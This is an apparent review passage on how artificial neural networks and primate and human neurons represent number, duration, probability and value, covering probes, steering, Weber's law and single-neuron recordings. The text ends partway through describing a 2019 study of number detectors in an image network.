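# How neural networks represent probability, time and quantity

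## What it means to represent a magnitude

A magnitude is a quantity that varies by degree, such as a number, a duration, a probability or a price. Humans and other animals can judge magnitudes without words. Psychologists have measured how finely they do so since the nineteenth century, and neuroscientists have more recently recorded the brain cells that respond to number and frequency. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, also handle magnitudes. A vision network may have to tell three dots from four, and a language model may have to compare two prices, date an event or judge how likely its own answer is to be right. Nobody builds a number line into these systems, so they learn whatever they represent about quantity during training. Finding these representations is a task for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations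 relate to its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field at length.

### Units, tokens and the residual stream

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a single number, called its activation, from the numbers it receives, and each layer passes its activations to the next. For a given input, a layer's activations form a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in the layer.

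A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Models also split written numbers into tokens, but they differ in how they do it. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tested two models on 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000. Llama-3 encoded 25 of them as single tokens, while Mistral split all 26 into multiple tokens.

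Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention, which in these models brings in information from earlier tokens, and part comes from a block that transforms each token's vector separately. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. In Llama-3-8B, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. According to Barez and colleagues, no operation in the residual stream singles out individual entries, so a magnitude can lie along any direction in that space and be spread across thousands of entries.

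### Four ways to code a number

In a summation code, a unit's response rises or falls steadily as the magnitude grows. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found such neurons in monkeys that saw between 2 and 32 dots. Most units of the image networks in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025) respond similarly, and their activity covers its full range between 1 and 50 items. *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) describes thermometer coding, a simple form of summation code that modellers often use, in which seven active units stand for 7 and eight stand for 8.

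In a tuned code, each unit responds most to one preferred magnitude and less to magnitudes further from it. Neuroscientists also call this a labelled-line code. In a periodic code, responses repeat as the magnitude grows, like the last digit of a number when counting up.

The remaining possibility is that a magnitude corresponds to the whole activation vector's position along a straight direction or a curve. If the direction is straight, larger numbers push the vector further the same way. Researchers call the curve or surface that activations trace a manifold. The linear representation hypothesis holds that directions are effective basic units of representation. Barez and colleagues find good evidence for its weak version, in which only some concepts are best represented this way, and substantial evidence against its strong version, in which all are.

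The table encodes 7, 8 and 70 under each scheme with made-up vectors. The distances are ordinary straight-line distances between the points.

| Code | 7 | 8 | 70 | 7 to 8 | 7 to 70 | 8 to 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation: one unit outputs n/10, another 10 − n/10 | (0.7, 9.3) | (0.8, 9.2) | (7, 3) | 0.14 | 8.91 | 8.77 |
| Tuned: three units prefer 7, 8 and 70 | (1, 0.8, 0) | (0.8, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.28 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
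| Periodic: a circle that repeats every 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) | (1, 0) | 0.62 | 1.62 | 1.18 |
| Direction: log₁₀ n steps along (0.6, 0.8) | (0.51, 0.68) | (0.54, 0.72) | (1.11, 1.48) | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

In all of these codes, 7 and 8 are the closest pair, but the distance to 70 varies. In this summation code, distance grows in proportion to the numerical difference. In the tuned code it levels off, so 7 would be as far from 700 as from 70 if 700 had its own unit. On the circle only the last digit matters, so 70 shares a point with 10 and 20 and is closer to 8 than to 7. A circle that repeated every 9 would put 7 and 70 at the same point, since they differ by 63. A network with a periodic code therefore needs several periods or another code alongside it. The last row shows logarithmic compression, in which 7 is as far from 70 as 70 is from 700.

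These labels overlap because "summation" and "tuned" describe what one unit does, while "direction" and "curve" describe what many units do together. As the magnitude changes, the activations of the two summation units in the table follow a straight line through activation space, and those of a row of tuned units follow a curve. The single-unit labels suit brain research, where electrodes record individual cells.

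The task may influence which code appears. Nieder (2017), in *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex*, points out that neurons showed a summation code in monkeys that judged whether one vibration was faster than another, but a tuned code in monkeys that matched exact numbers of dots or sounds. He suspects that relative judgements favour a summation code and absolute judgements a tuned one, though no one had tested both tasks on the same magnitude. Noise can also make one code look like the other. Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, simulated units whose activity only rose or fell with the logarithm of a number from 1 to 5, and added random noise. The standard analysis then classified many of them as tuned to 2, 3 or 4.

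### Weber's law

Ernst Heinrich Weber's rule of 1834 is that the smallest noticeable difference between two stimuli is a fixed fraction of their magnitude:

ΔS/S = k

Here S is the magnitude, ΔS the smallest change that an observer reliably notices, and k the Weber fraction. An observer with k = 0.2 can just tell 10 dots from 12, or 100 from 120. *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined* (Park and Starns, 2015) reports a median Weber fraction of 0.16 among 110 students who picked the larger of two dot arrays. Individual values ranged from 0.08 to 0.41.

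A logarithmic scale with constant noise produces the law in a few steps. Suppose that the internal response to S is log S plus random noise, and that the noise has the same standard deviation σ for every S. The observer notices a change once the average response has moved by some fixed multiple c of that noise:

log(S + ΔS) − log S = cσ

The left side equals log(1 + ΔS/S), so ΔS/S = e^(cσ) − 1, which does not depend on S. If cσ is 0.18, the Weber fraction is about 0.2 for both ten dots and a thousand.

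A logarithmic scale with constant noise produces ratio-dependent errors, but those errors alone cannot establish that a scale is logarithmic. *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli* (Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli, 2024) defines sensitivity as the slope of the mean response divided by the standard deviation of the noise. A logarithmic response to a stimulus of magnitude S has slope 1/S, so constant noise makes sensitivity proportional to 1/S, which is Weber's law. A linear response has a constant slope, but it gives the same sensitivity if the standard deviation of its noise grows in proportion to S. Infinitely many other pairings of response and noise do the same.

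Response times can help distinguish the linear and logarithmic accounts. Park and Starns compared trials of 12 against 9 dots with trials of 21 against 18, which have the same difference but larger totals. With the larger totals, accuracy fell from 85 to 76 per cent and responses slowed from 526 to 538 milliseconds. If the scale were linear and noise grew with number, the less accurate responses should have been faster, so the result favours the logarithmic account, at least for this task. The law itself is only an approximation. In the meta-analysis *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, discrimination followed it on average, but individual results deviated widely in both directions.

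Researchers can directly inspect the spacing of an artificial network's activations. They still have to test its behaviour separately, because a trained network normally produces identical activations for identical input, and without noise a logarithmic scale does not reduce its accuracy.

### Probes and the scores that go with them

A linear probe is a small model that predicts a quantity from a network's activations:

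prediction = w · h + b

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. For the summation code in the table, a probe with w = (5, −5) and b = 50 computes 5 × 0.7 − 5 × 9.3 + 50 = 7 for the number 7, and it also recovers 8 and 70. A probe with w = (10, 0) and b = 0 recovers all three numbers too, but it ignores the second unit. Researchers find w and b by minimising the squared error on examples with known answers, and this procedure doesn't favour the units that the network itself relies on.

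R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a probe's predictions account for. Suppose the true values are 2, 4 and 6 and the probe predicts 3, 4 and 5. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances of the true values from their mean add up to 8, so R² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and a probe can score below 0 on new data.

Testing a probe on new data matters because a probe with enough weights can fit any training data. Cacioli fitted one with 4,096 weights to only 26 numbers and obtained an R² of 1.0 at every layer, a result due to the number of weights and not evidence about the network. A probe may also succeed by memorising individual words, so researchers run control tasks with random labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes.

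For yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer is right, the usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model gives ten answers at 80 per cent confidence and eight are right, it is well calibrated at that level; if only six are right, it is overconfident. Halving every confidence score would make a well-calibrated model underconfident but would not change its AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the answers.

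### Steering and patching

Probes only observe. To find out what a network does with its activations, researchers have to change them.

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, usually a scaled copy of a direction that represents some concept (*One Token Can Be Enough*, 2026). If a direction represents the size of a number, steering along it should make the model's numerical answers larger or smaller.

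Patching replaces activations from one run with those from another. Lincroft and colleagues take an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and insert it at the same layer and position in a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation contained enough information to produce the difference. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information is elsewhere.

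### Decodable, orderly, used

Studies of magnitude make three claims that are easy to confuse. A magnitude is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. It is orderly if the activations are arranged as the magnitudes are, with neighbouring values close together. The network uses it if changing the information about it in the activations changes the output as a change in the magnitude should.

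A probe can decode numbers from a network's activations even if the network doesn't represent their order. For example, a network could have a hundred units, one for each number from 1 to 100, with only the matching unit active. A probe with weights 1 to 100 would read every number perfectly, yet the activations for 7 would be exactly as far from those for 8 as from those for 70. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) raised the same concern about their probes for latitude and longitude. A model might record only which country a place is in, and the probe would then supply the country's coordinates.

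Being able to decode a magnitude from a network's activations also does not show that the network uses it. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations. They then replaced one person's value along a probe's direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. The ordinary least-squares probe fitted the birth years best, but swapping values along its direction left the squared error against the other person's decade at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, fitted the years less closely, but swapping along its direction reduced the error to 7.1.

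Least squares can give a trivial correlation a very large weight. Along each principal axis of the activations, it sets the probe's weight to the covariance with the target divided by the variance of the activations, and where the activations barely vary, the divisor is close to zero. The ridge penalty limits these weights by adding a constant to the divisor. Testing on new data exposed the bad probe in Llama, but not in a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also examined. There, the least-squares probe decoded new sequences very well, yet intervening with it had almost no effect on the output. They chose the strength of the ridge penalty by its effect under intervention, so using ridge regression does not by itself guarantee a good probe.

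*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split for a true-or-false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing the features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's answers. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent.

A network can also represent numbers in order without using that order to compare them. In both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, Cacioli found logarithmic spacing of numbers in all 16 of the later layers he examined. Mistral still scored 50 per cent, which is chance, when it had to say which of two written numbers was larger. In Llama, a push along the magnitude direction at layer 5 moved its comparisons about four times as much as pushes in random directions. At layer 23, where the order was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. The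 layer 5 effect was small, an average shift of 2.8 percentage points, and the direction came from the overfitted probe with 26 data points, though a separate check supported it. The null result at layer 23 also doesn't rule out that Llama uses magnitude there in a way that a push along one straight line does not disturb.

Whether a network must use information in order to represent it is partly a matter of definition. One of the philosopher Harding's criteria for representation is that the system uses the information to perform its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria and objects that tying the definition to particular tasks makes it less general. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that both predicts a concept and affects behaviour related to it. By that standard, a successful probe identifies only a candidate feature, because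 it shows that the concept can be predicted but not that behaviour is affected.

### Stated, inferred and self-referring magnitudes

Some magnitudes are stated in the input. Cacioli, for example, gave models sentences of the form "The number 70 is a quantity". A probe that succeeds on such sentences may be detecting the token or its digits rather than a representation of magnitude.

The network has to infer other magnitudes. Gurnee and Tegmark ran bare names such as "Cleopatra" through Llama-2 models and trained probes to predict the year of death, which appears nowhere in the input. The probe for the largest model reached an R² of 0.835 on people it was not trained on. The number of dots in a picture is also an inferred magnitude, as is a belief state, the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden causes of a sequence after seeing part of it. For inferred magnitudes,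 the rival explanation is that the probe computes the number itself from associated facts, such as a country or an era.

A model's chance of answering a question correctly is a magnitude that describes the model itself. It can't be looked up and can differ between models, so researchers have to measure it, for example by asking the model the question ten times and recording 0.8 if it answers correctly eight times. A probe trained on such values may detect how hard the question is in general rather than anything specific to this model. Researchers can distinguish the two only by using questions on which models differ.

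## Recordings from single neurons in monkeys and humans

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Researchers can record the spikes of a single neuron with a fine electrode. The neuron's firing rate, the number of spikes per second, corresponds roughly to the activation of an artificial unit. Most single-neuron recordings in research on number come from two parts of the rhesus monkey brain. One is the prefrontal cortex, at the front, which holds information in working memory. The other is the posterior parietal cortex, further back, which includes the walls and floor of a fold called the intraparietal sulcus.

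### Neurons tuned to number

Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, recorded from two monkeys that performed a delayed match-to-numerosity task. In each trial, the monkey gripped a lever and looked at a central point. A sample display of one to five dots appeared for 800 milliseconds, and the monkey had to remember the number for one second until a test display appeared. If the test display contained the same number of dots, the monkey earned juice by releasing the lever. If it contained one dot more or one fewer, the monkey had to keep holding the lever until a second test display, which always matched.

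Larger sets of dots usually cover more area and look denser, so a monkey could succeed without judging number. Nieder and Miller therefore varied the sizes and positions of the dots and showed 100 different images of each number per session. In control displays, they also equalised total area or changed the density, and the monkeys' choices still followed number.

Of 352 prefrontal neurons, 131 (37 per cent) were selective for number while the sample was visible, and 111 (32 per cent) were selective during the delay. These neurons followed a tuned code, in which each neuron fires most for a preferred number. The higher a neuron's preferred number, the wider its tuning curve, which plots its firing rate against the number of dots.

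Unlike error rates, the shape of these curves can help to distinguish a linear internal scale from a logarithmic one. On a linear scale, tuning curves should be symmetric when plotted against number. On a logarithmic scale, they should be symmetric when plotted against the logarithm of number, so a neuron that prefers 4 would respond about equally to 2 and 8. Nieder and Miller fitted symmetric bell curves to the responses during the sample, with an R² of 0.72 on a linear scale, 0.83 on a square-root scale, 0.86 on a cube-root scale and 0.89 on a logarithmic scale. On the logarithmic scale, the curves were also about equally wide for all preferred numbers, as Weber's law requires. The data clearly favour a compressed scale, but they barely distinguish a logarithmic scale from a cube-root one. Efficient coding is one proposed explanation for the compression.

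Because five numbers give few points on a tuning curve, *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities in the Monkey Prefrontal Cortex* (Nieder and Merten, 2007) extended the range to 30. Of 519 prefrontal neurons, 29 per cent were selective for number during the sample and 27 per cent during the delay. Their preferred numbers covered every number tested, though 1 was the most common, and the curves again had a constant width on a logarithmic scale. When a monkey made a mistake, neurons responded to their preferred number at only about 70 per cent of their usual rate.

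The neurons were individually less precise than the monkeys, with an average Weber fraction of 1.20 against 0.42 for the monkeys' choices. Nieder and Merten suggest that behaviour relies on the most sensitive neurons, though combining many imprecise neurons would also improve precision. Humans do no better than monkeys on this task when they cannot count. In *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, Nieder (2020) reports a Weber fraction of 0.55 both for 20 adults and for two monkeys matching 4 to 30 briefly shown dots. That figure is not comparable with the 0.16 for students who picked the larger of two arrays, because the task and the threshold differ.

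Some of these neurons respond to number in both sight and hearing. In an experiment that Nieder (2017) describes, monkeys matched either a series of dots or a series of sounds to a dot display. During the delay, 13 per cent of prefrontal neurons were tuned to number for both dots and sounds. Earlier stages of processing are less general. In *Temporal and Spatial Enumeration Processes in the Primate Parietal Cortex*, Nieder, Diester and Tudusciuc (2006) found that dots shown one after another engaged different parietal neurons from dots shown together. Once the monkey had seen the whole set, another group of neurons represented the total in both cases.

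### Neurons that rise or fall with number

Roitman and colleagues found a different code in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a parietal region whose neurons respond to particular places in the visual field and help to plan eye movements. They located the patch to which each neuron responded, then showed 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots inside it for 400 milliseconds. The monkey only had to look at a target on the opposite side. It did not have to judge the number of dots, although the number predicted how much juice it would get. One number appeared in half of the trials and earned 0.10 millilitres, while any other earned 0.15.

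Of 57 neurons, 35 were sensitive to number, and 30 of these responded most to either the smallest or the largest number tested. In a regression analysis, 14 neurons fired more as number increased and 17 fired less. Between 2 and 32 dots, the average firing rate rose by 22 spikes per second in the first group and fell by 20 in the second. Changing which number earned the smaller reward made no difference, and neither did the dots' total area, size or density. For most pairs of numbers, firing rates began to differ about 40 milliseconds after the dots appeared, no later for large numbers than for small ones. This timing suggests the neurons registered the dots all at once instead of counting them.

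Nieder and Miller had recorded from the same area in 2004 and found that only 10 of 77 neurons were tuned. Roitman and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the position of the displays. Nieder and Miller showed their dots near the centre of gaze, whereas most LIP neurons respond to places further out. The two experiments also differed in the range of numbers and in the monkeys' task, so it is unclear which difference changed the code.

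### Whether summation neurons feed tuned ones

Both codes could belong to one circuit. In Dehaene and Changeux's 1993 model, the first stage gives every object the same amount of activity, whatever its size. Summation units then add up this activity, and tuned units combine the sums. For example, if one summation unit switches on at three items and another at four, a tuned unit that the first excites and the second inhibits will be active only when there are exactly three. Roitman and colleagues propose that the graded neurons they recorded supply such sums to the tuned neurons in other parietal areas and the prefrontal cortex.

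In *Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number" in primate parietal and prefrontal cortices* (2013), Viswanathan and Nieder reported neurons tuned to number in monkeys that had not been trained to discriminate it. If summation came first and training produced the tuned neurons, these monkeys should have had only summation neurons. The tuned neurons were in the prefrontal cortex and in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), at the bottom of the sulcus. The VIP neurons coded number earlier than the prefrontal neurons, as one would expect if the information travels from the parietal to the frontal lobe. After the monkeys had learned to discriminate number, VIP neurons responded as before, while prefrontal responses grew stronger (Viswanathan and Nieder, 2015).

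Chen and Verguts simulated noisy summation units in reply to the 2013 result. Most of the recorded neurons preferred 1 or 5, the ends of the range, as rising and falling neurons would. The simulation also reproduced a finer detail in VIP, where more neurons preferred 4 than 3, and more preferred 3 than 2. A rising logarithmic curve is nearly flat at its upper end, so noise can easily make the response to 4 exceed the response to 5. However, Chen and Verguts chose the amount of noise in each area to fit the data.

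Repeated measurements can test this explanation, because a preference for 3 that arose from noise should not recur in new trials. Nieder and Merten split their trials in half and found that the preferred numbers from the two halves correlated at 0.80 during the sample period. Summation neurons that always preferred 1 or 30 would also raise that correlation, but the recorded neurons' preferences covered all the numbers in between. The tuning curves of neurons preferring 1 and 30 were also narrower than average, whereas summation neurons should have shallow curves. These results are fairly strong evidence for a tuned code in the prefrontal cortex of trained monkeys. They do not establish whether untrained animals have the same code, and there could still be summation neurons at an earlier stage.

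Recordings from patients fit this arrangement. In *Intracranial recordings show evidence of numerosity tuning in human parietal cortex* (van Dijk, de Jong and colleagues, 2022), two of three patients had parietal sites tuned to number, one responding most to 7 dots and the other to 1. Other sites, further back in the visual system, responded more strongly the more dots there were. But each electrode pooled the activity of many neurons, and displays with more dots also had more edges, which visual cortex responds to regardless of number. According to The Scientist's *Infographic*, some researchers doubt that a separate stage in visual cortex extracts number. Both kinds of neuron exist, but the recordings come from different animals, tasks and areas, and none shows a connection from a summation neuron to a tuned one. Units that resemble number neurons also appear in artificial image networks,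 where researchers can inspect every connection.

### Number neurons in humans

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. They choose the locations for medical reasons, so recordings from individual number neurons in humans come mainly from the medial temporal lobe, a region best known for its role in memory, rather than from the areas studied in monkeys.

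In *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018) recorded from single neurons while patients did simple calculations with dots or numerals. Some neurons responded to the number of dots and others to numerals, but none represented both. The dot neurons had graded tuning curves, so one that preferred 3 also responded somewhat to 2 and 4. Each numeral neuron responded to one numeral, and its response to the others did not depend on how close they were in value. This difference could explain why people estimate the number of items in a set only approximately but can tell a written 8 from a written 9 exactly.

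People can judge the number of items quickly and almost without error up to about four, but become slower and less accurate above that. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether this reflects two mechanisms or a single one whose errors are too small to notice when there are few items. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2023) addressed this question in *Distinct neuronal representation of small and large numbers in the human medial temporal lobe*. According to the University of Bonn, 17 patients saw dots for half a second and said whether their number was odd or even. The neurons' coding changed at around 4, close to the point where the patients began to make mistakes. Neurons that preferred small numbers were more sharply tuned, and other numbers suppressed their firing. Above 4, neurons became less selective as the number increased. The result favours two mechanisms in humans. Nieder and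 Merten found no such break in monkeys, where the tuning curves for small and large numbers had the same width on a logarithmic scale. The studies also differed in brain region and task, so their findings do not directly conflict.

*Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero in the human medial temporal lobe* (Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment that added empty displays and the numeral 0. Some neurons responded to zero in each format, and their activity placed zero at the start of the number line. But the neurons distinguished empty displays from small sets more sharply than small sets from one another.

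### Neurons tuned to a planned number of movements

A number neuron may code what the animal has seen or what it is about to do. These are hard to separate in matching tasks, because the monkey always responds with a single lever release. In *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder (2026) trained two monkeys to make a specified number of movements. A monkey saw between one and five dots, or a numeral from 1 to 5, and waited for one second. It then released a handle that many times and looked at a confirmation mark when it had finished. The signals for each release came at irregular intervals, so the monkey could not rely on rhythm. The monkeys produced the right number in 61 and 56 per cent of trials, where chance was 12.5 per cent.

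While the instruction was visible, only 21 of 247 VIP neurons (8.5 per cent) were selective for number alone, compared with 85 (34.4 per cent) during the wait. Of those 85, 40 preferred 1 and only 5 preferred 3. Summation neurons whose firing falls as number rises could partly explain this pattern, although Seidler and colleagues found that the preferred numbers were consistent across two halves of the trials. A classifier trained on the whole population identified the instructed number in 66.5 per cent of trials, where chance was 20 per cent. When trained on dots and tested on numerals, it reached 60 per cent. The human neurons had represented dots and numerals separately, but in this task both formats called for the same movements.

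The monkeys' mistakes help to separate the planned number from the instruction. Suppose that a neuron prefers 3 and the monkey makes three movements when told to make two. In such trials, the neurons' activity was 102 per cent of its normal level for their preferred number, compared with 70 per cent when the monkey correctly made one movement fewer than that number. When the monkey made one movement too few, the corresponding figures were 86 and 78 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Using activity from before the first movement, a classifier correctly predicted whether the monkey would make one movement too many, one too few or the right number in 47 to 55 per cent of trials, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.

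### Duration, probability, confidence and value

Some neurons represent durations by changing the speed of their activity. In *Flexible Timing by Temporal Scaling of Cortical Responses* (2018), Wang, Narain and colleagues trained monkeys to wait either 800 or 1,500 milliseconds before moving. Many neurons in the medial frontal cortex went through the same pattern of activity during both intervals, stretched or compressed to fit. A neuron that peaked halfway through the short interval, at 400 milliseconds, would peak at about 750 in the long one. Other neurons respond most strongly to a particular duration. Nieder's 2017 article cites recordings of such frontal neurons in monkeys that pressed a button rhythmically. The neurons preferred similar intervals whether the monkeys followed sights or sounds.

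Yang and Shadlen (2007), in *Probabilistic Reasoning by Neurons*, studied how LIP neurons combine evidence about probability. Two monkeys saw four shapes, one after another, and then chose between a red and a green target. Each of ten possible shapes had a weight w, and the sum of the four weights set the chance that red would pay:

P(red) = 10^(Σw) / (1 + 10^(Σw))

Weights of 0.9, −0.3, 0.5 and −0.7 add up to 0.4, which gives a chance of about 72 per cent. As each shape appeared, LIP neurons raised or lowered their firing roughly in proportion to its weight. The running sum of weights is the logarithm of the odds, so these neurons followed a summation code for log odds.

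Kiani and Shadlen (2009) recorded from the same brain area to study confidence, in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons in the Parietal Cortex*. Monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, when 0 to 51 per cent of the dots moved together. In half of the trials they could decline to answer and take a smaller, certain reward. They did so more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned the safe option down, they were more accurate than on equally difficult trials where it was not available, so they were using some information about their own chance of being right. The activity of LIP neurons carried information about both the decision and the confidence in it. The neurons fired strongly before a choice of one direction, weakly before a choice of the other, and at an intermediate level before a safe choice.

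In *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) measured value by letting monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey chose one drop of juice A as often as three drops of juice B, a drop of A was worth three of B to that monkey. They recorded from 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. The firing of some neurons varied with the value of one juice on offer, that of others with the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and that of others with which juice it chose. The value responses followed a summation code and did not depend on where the offers appeared or which way the monkey moved its eyes.

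Dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal the difference between a reward and what the animal expected:

prediction error = reward received − reward expected

If a cue signals a 0.25 probability of receiving one unit of juice, the expected reward is 0.25 units. The prediction error is then +0.75 when the juice arrives and −0.25 when it does not. In *Discrete Coding of Reward Probability and Uncertainty by Dopamine Neurons*, Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz (2003) showed monkeys cues that signaled reward probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. As the probability increased, dopamine neurons responded more strongly to the cue and less strongly to the juice. Many also gradually increased their firing between the cue and the outcome, and this increase was largest at a probability of 0.5, where the outcome was most uncertain.

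### One magnitude system or several

Walsh (2003), in *A Theory of Magnitude*, proposed that time, space and quantity share a single system in the parietal cortex. He argued that a common scale would make it easier to act, since catching a ball, for example, requires an animal to combine distance, speed and timing. The theory also explains why judgements of these magnitudes interfere with one another, as when people judge a larger stimulus to last longer.

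In *Neuronal Population Coding of Continuous and Discrete Quantity in the Primate Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Tudusciuc and Nieder (2007) had monkeys match the number of dots in some trials and the length of a line in others. Some neurons in the intraparietal sulcus coded number, some coded length and some coded both, and all three kinds were intermingled. Nieder (2012) interprets such overlapping groups, which also include neurons that code proportions, as support for a general magnitude system.

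Overlap between the neurons that code number and those that code length does not by itself show that the brain represents both on a common scale. If a fifth of the neurons in an area coded number and an independent fifth coded length, 4 per cent would code both by chance. A neuron that codes both may also prefer few dots but long lines, in which case it does not represent "more" on a common scale. Neurons that code only one magnitude are evidence against the strict version of the theory, in which a single population codes all magnitudes.

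Neurons also encode different magnitudes in different ways, which is a further difficulty for Walsh's proposal. Nieder's 2017 article describes an experiment in which monkeys compared the frequency of vibrations on a fingertip with that of sound pulses. Almost half of the task-selective neurons in one frontal area responded to both senses, and about half of those changed their firing in the same direction for both. Some neurons therefore encode frequency across touch and hearing, as some encode number across sight and hearing, but frequency had a summation code and number a tuned one. Nieder concludes that there is probably no single code for magnitude. The recordings fit a looser version of Walsh's proposal, in which neighbouring and partly overlapping groups of neurons encode different magnitudes.

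### Silencing and stimulating neurons

Recordings show that a magnitude can be decoded from the activity of neurons and that their responses to it are orderly. Weaker firing on error trials suggests that the animal uses those responses, but this evidence is still correlational. A lapse of attention may both reduce the firing of a monkey's number neurons and lead it to choose badly, without the reduced firing causing the bad choice.

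Researchers can test whether the brain uses an area's number signals by silencing that area. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* describes an experiment in which DeWind and colleagues inactivated LIP or VIP in monkeys. The monkeys became worse at judging number, but their colour judgements worsened by a similar amount. The areas may contribute attention or general decision-making to the task, rather than something specific to number. An earlier inactivation study by Sawamura and colleagues, however, suggested that parietal number neurons matter for behaviour.

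*Dissociated Functional Significance of Decision-Related Activity in the Primate Dorsal Stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) reports that silencing LIP had little effect on monkeys' decisions about the motion of dots, although LIP neurons closely follow the build-up of evidence about that motion. Silencing the middle temporal area, which supplies motion signals, severely impaired the decisions. Other areas may compensate when LIP is silenced, so the result does not prove that LIP normally plays no part. It does show that a strong correlation between neurons' activity and a decision variable is poor evidence that the decision depends on those neurons.

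Evidence from brain injuries in humans has similar limits. People can lose the ability to calculate after damage near the junction of the parietal, occipital and temporal lobes, or in the frontal lobe (Nieder and Dehaene, 2009). Such damage destroys many kinds of neuron at once, so it can suggest that a region is involved in calculation but not whether its neurons use a tuned code or a summation code.

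Stimulation can be more specific when the relevant neurons share a chemical marker. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats. Rats normally learn little about a new cue if another cue already predicts the reward, because there is no prediction error. When the researchers activated the dopamine neurons at the moment of reward, the rats did learn about the new cue, as they would have after a real error. An equivalent test for number would activate only the neurons that respond most to four and check whether the monkey then chooses four dots. An ordinary electrode can't do this where neurons tuned to different numbers lie side by side, because it excites them together.

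## Recordings from units in image and vision-language networks

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, show the network as many pictures as they like and switch off only the units they choose, whereas silencing part of a monkey's brain affects many neurons at once. They have therefore repeated the monkey experiments on image networks and, more recently, on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures.

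### Networks that learned to reproduce images

In 2012, Stoianov and Zorzi trained a generative network, which learns to reproduce its input images instead of classifying them. They gave it 51,200 images of up to 32 objects without telling it how many each contained. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* reports that some units came to respond to the number of objects and others to their size. The number units used a summation code and covered particular parts of the image, like the LIP neurons that Roitman and colleagues had recorded. According to *Probabilistic Models and Generative Neural Networks*, a linear classifier reading the network's top layer could compare two sets, and the model's judgements of number followed the same pattern as those of humans and animals.

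In *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019), Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues gave 144 networks of this kind and 40 people the same pairs of dot displays. A classifier on top of each network learned to pick the display with more dots. The networks' Weber fraction fell from 0.32 after one pass through the training images to 0.22 after 200 passes. Early in training, the total perimeter of the dots predicted the networks' choices better than the number of dots did. By the end, number was the best predictor, but dot size and spacing still biased the networks' choices, and they also biased the choices of 35 of the 40 people.

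Perimeter is hard to rule out as a cue. If n dots of radius r have a total area A = nπr², their total perimeter is

P = 2πrn = 2√(πAn)

When total area stays constant, four times as many dots have twice the total perimeter. A unit that responds to edges can therefore track number even in images that control for area.

### The selection test of 2019

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, tested a convolutional network trained only to recognise objects. Each unit in the network combines the activations from a small patch of the layer below and outputs zero if the result is negative. After training on about 1.2 million photographs, the network put 49.9 per cent of new ones into the correct one of 1,000 categories. Nasr and colleagues then removed the classification stage and recorded the activations of the 37,632 units in the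 last remaining layer while showing the network sets of dots.

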